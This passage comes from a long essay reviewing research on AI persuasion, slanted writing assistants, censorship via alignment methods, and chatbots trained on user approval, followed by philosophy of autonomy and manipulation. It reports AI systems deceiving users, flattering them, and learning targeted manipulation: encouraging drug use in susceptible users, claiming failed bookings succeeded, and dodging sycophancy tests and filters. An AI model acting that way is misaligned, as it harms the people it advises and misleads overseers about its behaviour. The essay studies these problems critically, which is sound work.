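Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, accept the laboratory evidence that AI can be at least as persuasive as non-experts. As of February 2026, they found little evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world or worked better there than content written by people. They add that distributing a message often costs more than producing it, and that investigators of AI-assisted influence operations found little sign that people shared the material widely. Since then, the experiment with debaters and canvassers has extended the laboratory finding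 to expert persuaders, but it doesn't address the difficulty of reaching an audience.

That problem may be smaller for the companies that run popular chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already come to them every week.

### Advice with a hidden aim

People who ask a chatbot for advice are already willing to listen, and don't expect it to be selling anything. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when the chatbot has a hidden aim. In it, 1,035 people in the US and UK discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. For some, secret instructions gave the model an aim that served someone else, such as encouraging people to invest more, even at high risk. For others, the secret aim was to benefit the user, or there was none. Participants rated their belief in a related statement before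 and after the conversation.

The researchers first tried four existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. The results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. A safeguard that scans for manipulative phrases could therefore miss conversations that change people's minds and flag ones that don't.

They then asked leading language models to predict the change in belief directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. A correlation of 0.4 means the predictions account for about 16% of the variation in belief change between people. A company could use such a predictor to warn users or to review its own chatbot.

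Someone else could use the predictor as a reward model. The correlation might overstate how well that would work, because a predictor can do well by identifying which people are easily persuaded. To choose between replies, it has to predict which one will persuade the same person more.

A model's hidden aim may matter more than its tactics. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and others in which people shifted toward harmful financial and emotional decisions after talking to a model with a hidden aim. A model given only the aim was almost as effective as one told to use particular psychological strategies.

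### Writing assistants with opinions

A writing assistant can influence people who never asked for its opinion. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on how social media affects society. Some participants had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text as they typed. The researchers had set it to favour social media for some of these participants and to oppose it for others.

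*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Bengio and colleagues put the change in belief at 13 percentage points and report that fewer than 30% of participants noticed the slant.

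Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The only figure for the size of the shift comes from a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, which gives about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text.

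Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The suggestions also changed opinions more than similar ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people partly write the biased view themselves. Earlier psychology experiments had found that writing in favour of a view can make people hold it.

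*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from those a slanted assistant had suggested. Suppose Maria writes to her council about the new airport, and the assistant keeps suggesting sentences about jobs. She might agree with them all and send a letter that never mentions the noise. Like the players in the squares game, she would not know what was missing. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't prove cause and effect.

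People also seem willing to let a model write their opinions for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs meant to express their views on political questions. They were asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Some paragraphs may have been accurate already, and participants had little reason to edit carefully. In ordinary use, though, other people would read such text as the writer's own opinion, so a slant could spread beyond the person using the assistant.

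These experiments avoid one of the sceptics' main objections, because nobody has to persuade users to sit through a political discussion. But the researchers slanted the assistants deliberately and measured attitudes soon after people finished writing. The results do not show how strongly commercial assistants slant their suggestions on political questions, or whether a few slanted suggestions still affect attitudes a month later.

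### Alignment methods in the hands of censors

Alignment methods are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to explain how to build bombs. In the conference paper *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the same techniques can hide historical facts or promote a government's views. The techniques do not depend on whose values the model is given, so whoever sets those values also partly decides what its users read.

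They describe three stages at which a company or government can intervene.

| Stage | What it requires | How deep the change goes | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the text a model learns from | Control of the whole training process and a great deal of computing power | The model never learns the material | Chinese companies remove text that contains banned political keywords |
| Post-training | Access to the weights and moderate to high computing power | It lasts, though further training can undo it | China's internet regulator has companies prepare questions that models must refuse |
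| Hidden instructions and filters during use | Access to the running system | Shallow, but immediate | The company behind the chatbot Grok changed its instructions |

The best-documented evidence comes from China, where the law requires AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for a model to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal. Western models also give partly censored answers in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so much influence over the text available for training. The models' developers may not have intended this.

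Private owners can do the same. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's answers soon changed. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler.

The best reply, which Ball and Hackemann discuss, is that censors have other tools. China can block foreign models, and it censored newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed. Several of the examples also involve keyword lists and plain written instructions, which depend little on recent alignment research. Abandoning that research would therefore do little to stop a determined censor, and would make models more dangerous in other ways. Ball and Hackemann agree that the research should continue.

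The reply is convincing about outright censorship but weaker about manipulation, because readers can tell that a website is blocked more easily than they can tell that an answer is slanted. Grok's praise of Hitler drew attention to the change in its instructions. With better alignment methods, an owner might change a model's position on one subject without changing its other answers, which would be much harder to notice.

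Ball and Hackemann want independent audits of how companies align their models, better tests for political bias, and enough competition to give users a real choice. Competition should help because users can compare answers from several models, but only if they notice a slant or have some reason to look for one. Most people in the writing experiments did not notice the slant.

They studied what models say and refuse to say, but did not measure whether this changed anyone's beliefs. The persuasion experiments make it plausible that some people's beliefs would change, particularly on subjects where they have few other sources. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access to persuasive AI would not remove this problem. If every party in an election used the same company's model, that company could still favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

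## 2023 to 2026: language models trained on their users' approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers picked an opinion and scored models on how far they moved people toward it. Companies that run chatbots mostly want people to like the answers and come back, which they can measure with a thumbs-up button, a star rating or a count of return visits. Training models on these measures can change users without anyone choosing a belief for them, if the replies that earn approval also make users surer that they are right or less willing to do without the chatbot.

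### Why people approve of bad advice

Suppose Maria has fallen out with her brother over who looks after their mother, and she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to stop answering his calls. She rates the reply within a minute. If the chatbot tells her she was right, she will probably feel better, and her thumbs-up will record that feeling. Whether the advice was good depends on how she and her brother are getting on in six months, when nobody will ask her to rate it again.

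People also rate work they can't check. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight when the booking failed, the customer is satisfied until they get to the airport.

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) criticises an assumption that machine learning shares with economics, that people's choices reveal what they want. Taken strictly, this assumption implies that addiction can't exist, because anyone who keeps choosing a drug must want it. Lehman argues that personal growth is often uncomfortable, so a system that maximises continued use will favour whatever is familiar and easy. People's choices are a fair guide to what is good for them when the things that attract them also meet their needs, but a much worse guide when someone has designed a product to be attractive.

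Training widens the gap because it continues after the easy improvements run out. Let x be how approvingly a chatbot answers people like Maria, and suppose that the benefit to her, B, and her rating, R, are

$$B = 10 + 4x - 2x^2 \qquad R = B + 4x$$

Maria enjoys all the approval she gets. Some of it helps, because she won't listen to a cold answer, but an answer with too much leaves out criticism she needs.

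| Approval (x) | Benefit (B) | Rating (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |

Training on ratings increases the benefit to Maria until x = 1. Between there and x = 2, where training stops, her rating keeps rising but the benefit falls back to its starting level. A company that looks only at ratings would see steady improvement throughout. In this example, early success is poor evidence of what further training will do.

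### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They set up four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could earn a good rating.

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
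|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim it had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Making the choice and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

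The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that compare pairs of replies. In each round, the model talked to the users and was then trained to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. The updated model talked to the users in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also developed it.

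Realistically, not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two types of user. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were of this type, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Like a feed, the model gained an advantage from treating users differently, and it could tell them apart by what they wrote.

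The researchers tried to prevent this in two ways. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the therapy and political conversations, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter had let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but it learned to discourage people from travelling instead. This is harder to catch because a question about the weather in New York looks like ordinary advice.

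Standard tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect these problems, as did a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was gone.

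As in the feed simulations, the researchers decided how the users would respond. They acknowledge that the conversations about risky choices are unrealistic. But the argument depends only on a few real users approving of harmful advice, and some surely do. I am more doubtful about the strength of the signal, because in real data those users' ratings would be a tiny part of the feedback, most of it on ordinary tasks like recipes and spreadsheets.

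A milder version of the problem has occurred with real people. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others, training on human ratings made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

### Training for return visits

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its customers' behaviour to keep them talking. The researchers labelled each reply in the app's records by what the user did next, such as sending more messages or pressing a button to get a different reply. They then trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it to pick the best of four replies at every turn, as Hackenburg and colleagues later did for persuasion.

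The company randomly assigned new users to the old system or to one of three reward models and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the old system.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

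The figures for return visits have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 people would have come back anyway, the best reward model would have raised that to 13.

Longer conversations and return visits were rather different targets. Avoiding replies that people rejected did more to bring them back than keeping them talking did. This suggests a fairly innocent explanation, that people had been leaving because of bad replies. But Irvine and colleagues measured only use and ratings, not whether users were lonelier after a month or glad of the time they had spent, so their results can't show whether the chatbots entertained people better or made it harder for them to stop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a video service that gets people to start a long series, which they then finish because they have already put in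 so many hours.

Star ratings were much less useful to the company than data on users' behaviour. About 84% of ratings were the top mark, and a reward model that predicted top marks lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could easily be chance. This gives companies a reason to train on behaviour instead of ratings. But giving a thumbs-up requires at least a hasty judgement, while someone may keep typing at two in the morning without making one.

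Irvine and colleagues next planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which would complete the optimisation loop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

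OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

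OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version. The model did well on the standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead. The A/B test used ratings, preferences and usage, so it probably shared the new reward signal's bias and could not serve as an independent check.

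On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's admission is the best evidence that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, especially since the company had little to gain from making it. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with only that signal removed. Models were also sycophantic before this update, and researchers don't know how much of that comes from the text used in pre-training. OpenAI also did not report how the update affected the people who used it.

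OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a model's release, and to give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change would help if it meant asking Maria six months later how things were with her brother. But training a system on longer-term satisfaction can also reward it more for changing what satisfies people.

### How agreeable models are now

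*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

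A model's approval is often hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. A model called this "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants in the researchers' experiments often described sycophantic models as objective or fair.

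OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was less sycophantic. In the company's own test, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that includes open-ended questions about personal problems. Both results can be true because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviors. A model may reject a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France and still tell her that she did what was right for her in a personal dispute.

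As of late 2026, companies seem to have reduced obvious flattery, but there is little sign that they have solved the subtler problem of models approving too readily of what people do. This conclusion is tentative because companies have already replaced many of the models in these tests.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either approved of their actions or criticised them. In the third, they talked with a model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much participants' ratings on seven-point scales differed between approving and critical replies.

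| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

A warmer style made no clear difference to these effects. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

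The experiments had no neutral group, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of approval and criticism, and someone who had asked nobody for advice could fall anywhere between the two groups. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in the live chats. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologise was not a mistake.

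Even so, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. At least in the imagined disputes, where most outsiders thought these people were wrong, they preferred the advice that made them less likely to put things right, and training a model on their ratings would produce more of that advice.

### Weeks of use

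The effects of a single conversation might wear off by the next morning. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

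On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

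Exposure was also low, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. People with the more expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes, compared with 4.4 for those using text. So design can affect how long people stay, although some of the difference may be because listening takes longer than reading.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combined this trial with an automated analysis of over three million real conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral, practical way, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. A model trained on approval might do the most harm to these heavy users, though the study did not test whether ChatGPT treated them differently.

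Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state, v is the direction in which those numbers move when the model becomes more relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose. A positive λ makes the model more like a companion, and a negative one makes it more like a tool. The researchers assigned the dose at random, so differences between users could not be explained by some of them having chosen a friendlier chatbot.

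The trials involved 3,532 people, some of whom used the model for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and also produced the most attachment. People came to see such models more as friends and showed signs of continuing to want them, but a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. A company that adjusted λ to make its chatbot as appealing as possible would therefore end up close to the value that creates the most attachment, even if it didn't intend to create any.

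### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for signs of harm in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations for cases in which Claude might lead someone to believe something false about the world, adopt a value judgement that was not their own, or act against their own values. For instance, Claude sometimes confirmed people's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote whole messages to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged.

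Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of severe cases among them. Severe cases also became more common over the period studied, and the researchers could not establish why.

Users rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than other conversations. But ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgement or sent a message it had written, and some of these people said they regretted what they had done. People who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Waiting for the consequences before asking for a rating might therefore correct for bad advice that people come to regret, but not for false beliefs they still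 hold.

The study is clearly limited because Anthropic was examining its own product, used its own models to do the classifying, and could see only what people typed. It measured the potential for harm much better than harm itself. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be giving up a decision, or may have already made it and want help with the wording.

### What longer studies would need to measure

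The ratings in all this research show what people liked at the time. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also found a change in people's judgement, but only immediately after the advice. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that a chatbot's design can change people beyond a single conversation, though it mainly changed their relationship with the chatbot. None of these studies shows that training on approval has permanently changed anyone's values or character.

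A better test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the same chatbot trained on ratings collected months later, or no chatbot. After six months, the researchers would take both chatbots away and see which effects lasted. They could ask Maria's brother whether she had called, since the chatbot may have influenced her own account. They could also ask participants to judge a new dispute without help.

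Such a study would have to look beyond averages. In the MIT trial, people's loneliness scores varied by about 0.77 points (one standard deviation) on a four-point scale. Suppose training on approval makes 2% of people a full point lonelier and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average effect is then 0.02 points, and by the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting it takes

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.77^2}{0.02^2} \approx 24{,}000$$

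people in each group. If researchers could identify in advance a tenth of users that included all the vulnerable ones, the average effect within that tenth would be 0.2 points, and about 240 people per group would be enough. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would reduce both numbers.

It would be hard to justify giving vulnerable people a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them. But companies already assign users to different versions of their models in A/B tests before a release. They could learn a lot by asking a sample of those users, with their consent, how they were doing six months later.

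## What shaping by optimisation would do to autonomy and self-government

If a six-month study found that a chatbot had made people less willing to settle quarrels with their families, it would show that they had changed, but not necessarily that they had lost autonomy, since most changes don't reduce it. Skinner denied that anyone is autonomous, so in his view shaping could not take autonomy away. Philosophers who reject that view disagree about what a shaped person loses. It might be control over which desires they act on, a say in how they came to have those desires, or the company and independence that people need to judge for themselves.

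### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of the first kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson 1982). Many animals have desires, but Frankfurt thought only people have desires about their desires, which he called second-order desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting it to move them to act. When someone does want a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt called this a second-order volition.

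Frankfurt compared two addicts who both give in to the drug. One hates his addiction and fights it, so he is moved by a desire he wants to be without. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may reason cleverly about how to get the drug but never considers whether he wants this desire to control him, so when he gives in, he isn't acting against any preference about which desires should move him.

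This fits a common complaint about apps well. If Maria scrolls until one in the morning and wishes she cared more about sleep, she resembles the unwilling addict. A feed that learns to keep her scrolling makes her less free by strengthening the desire she wants to resist.

Frankfurt's account works less well when the shaping is thorough. Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it has assigned them. These citizens could easily have the desires they want to have. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher levels of desire can't solve this, because indoctrination can produce those desires too. Watson adds that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so Frankfurt needs some reason to think it represents the whole person. Suppose Maria's feed also convinces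 her that good citizens stay up reading angry posts. She would then be freer than before by Frankfurt's test, because her inner conflict would be gone.

### Where a desire came from

In John Christman's account, as Mele (1993) quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Christman also required that nothing had stopped the person from reflecting, and that the reflection was reasonably rational and free of self-deception.

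People rarely watch their own desires form, so the test usually depends on what they would have done if they had. Maria never noticed that she was coming to enjoy angry posts. If someone had shown her each Sunday how her tastes had shifted that week, she probably would have objected in the first month. After a year she might look at the whole record and approve, because she would be judging it by her new tastes. Christman's extra conditions rule out that approval only if the feed interfered with her ability to reflect, and it may just have given her different things to reflect on.

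In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers. Ann works hard because she came to value hard work over many years. Beth is more easygoing until her dean has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. The two now think alike, and Beth may fully endorse her new values, so Frankfurt would have to treat them the same. Mele held that Beth lacks Ann's autonomy because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

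It is unclear whether a feed bypasses a person's judgment. Maria chose every post she clicked on and could have closed the app. But she chose each one because it looked interesting and never considered how those choices together were shaping her taste, so she did not control how it changed.

### Other people

Relational theories of autonomy, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, also consider a person's circumstances. People learn to judge by arguing with others, and they need enough confidence to trust their own conclusions. Other people can build up or wear down that confidence. Some of these philosophers treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy, while others, such as Marina Oshana, treat certain social conditions as part of what autonomy is. In Oshana's view, a contented slave is not autonomous even if he sincerely endorses his life, because someone else has power over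 it.

On this approach, Maria's autonomy depends partly on whether she has friends who read other news and whether she can leave the platform without losing touch with them. A companion chatbot could reduce her autonomy by gradually replacing the people who contradict her, even if it never argued for anything.

Oshana's version seems to deny autonomy to a nun who thought for years before taking a vow of obedience, and a government could use similar reasoning to overrule people it considers badly placed to choose. The weaker version avoids these problems because it is compatible with someone keeping good judgement in bad conditions. It still gives a practical reason to protect good conditions, without implying that everyone who lacks them has lost their autonomy.

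### Professor Plum

Designed people are a hard case because someone else chose their values, including the values they would use to judge that choice. Asking them whether they mind is therefore little help. But nobody chose their first values, so a theory of autonomy that excludes designed people may exclude everyone else too.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom built an argument on this difficulty. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe his four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills a person called White:

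1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain remotely. Just before he considers what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill.
2. The scientists do not intervene at the time. They have programmed Plum in advance to reason selfishly and reach the same decision.
3. There are no scientists, but Plum grew up in a selfish society that trained him to reason this way.
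4. Plum reasons the same way in an ordinary deterministic world, meaning one in which the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Nobody has manipulated him.

In all four cases Plum responds to reasons and approves of his own desires. Pereboom argues that Plum is not morally responsible in the first case, that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, and that Plum is therefore not responsible in the fourth. Pereboom wanted to show that nobody is responsible for anything in a deterministic world. But anyone who objects to engineered people and accepts ordinary upbringing also has to say where, between the first case and the third, shaping a person becomes acceptable.

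Frankfurt's view implies that there is no line between the cases, because the origin of Plum's reasoning does not matter and he is responsible even when the scientists press the button. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case and reaches a less blunt conclusion. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in that case and, if neighbouring cases really are alike, should stay undecided back to the first. He also points to new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically without their planning it, though we do not usually excuse what they do afterwards.

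Philosophers who want to draw a line between the cases have mostly tried two places. One is between the second and third, where the manipulators disappear. A thought experiment raises a difficulty for this line. An electromagnetic storm gives Natalie, a kind and gentle woman, a murderer's values overnight, and she kills her neighbour. If a victim of brainwashing deserves to be excused, Natalie seems to deserve it too, though nobody manipulated her.

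The other place to draw the line is after the first case, where the scientists stop interfering with a mind that is already at work. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer as accepting that Plum can be responsible in the second case. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) also separates off the first case, arguing that the button undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally at all, not just his freedom. But a line here leaves designed people on the same side as everyone else. In one of Mele's examples, a goddess creates an embryo knowing that it will grow into a man who performs a particular act thirty years later. Because the embryo has no abilities yet, she does not bypass any.

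Another of Fischer's suggestions is more useful here. He thinks our reaction to manipulated people is really about their autonomy, which he believes responsibility does not require. On this view, Maria can deserve blame for posting an insult even if she lost some autonomy when the feed gave her a taste for insults.

An optimisation loop measures the result of each attempt and tries again, so a person's resistance becomes information about what to try next. None of Pereboom's cases contains this feature. The goddess also acted only once, and the storm will not come back if Natalie recovers. The loop's effect on autonomy is a separate question from whether prediction alone threatens agency, which the 2022 forum post *Agency engineering* raises. A reader replied that being predictable does not make anyone unfree, which seems right, since the goddess would not have harmed the man by merely foreseeing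 his life.

### What makes influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, connect this with autonomy. They explain that people persuaded by open argument understand why they changed their minds and can stand by the result, while people who discover that someone manipulated them feel "played" and no longer understand their own motives.

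In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation can be open. He holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, we should believe what the evidence supports and feel guilty only when we have done wrong. To manipulate someone is to try to move them away from what you yourself consider ideal. A man who sulks until his wife cancels a trip is manipulating her if he knows she has nothing to feel guilty about, even if she sees what he is doing. If he believes she has wronged him, he is not manipulating her, though he may be mistaken.

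Both definitions need a manipulator with intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers what could replace them when a system learns to influence people without any human intending it. It examines four features:

- **Incentive.** Changing the person would raise the system's score in training. The system may still never learn to do it.
- **Intent.** We can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. One possible test, based on work by the AI researcher Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.
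- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The paper treats covertness as probably necessary. When people know about an influence, the paper calls it persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not. The claim about coercion is doubtful, because the sulking man's wife knows what he is doing and objects, but she is free to go on her trip.

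Harm is the hardest of the four to judge. Making organ donation the default uses people's inertia to increase registrations, and many people approve of the result. Shen and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong, which depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether the effect can be reversed. On this approach, manipulation can do some good and open persuasion can do harm.

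### A feed, a chatbot and a game

Three examples show how far these accounts disagree. In the first, a feed that maximises clicks gradually gives Maria a taste for angry posts, which she now enjoys. In the second, an operator who wants the new airport has a chatbot tell her true facts in favour of the airport and none against it. The third is the squares game, in which an algorithm hid one square's rewards where players were unlikely to look.

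| Account | Feed that changes tastes | Chatbot with true facts | Algorithm that hides rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Autonomous while she likes her new tastes | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| History (Christman) | Depends on whether she would have resisted | Depends on whether she would mind the selection | Not autonomous |
| Relational | Depends on her other company and sources | Depends on her other company and sources | No independent judgement within the game |
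| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Not manipulation, as nobody intends it | Manipulation if covert and exploitative | Probably manipulation |
| Noggle | Not manipulation | Depends on what the operator believes | Manipulation |
| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm | Covert; incentive and intent depend on the training; harm disputed | Incentive if trained to persuade; the rest varies | First three present; harm of a few cents |

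Frankfurt's account does not capture the problem in the game. The players wanted money and were content to want it, so their desires met his standard for autonomy even though they were wrong about the squares. Someone can therefore lose control of a decision without any change in what they want, and an account of autonomy based only on desires is incomplete.

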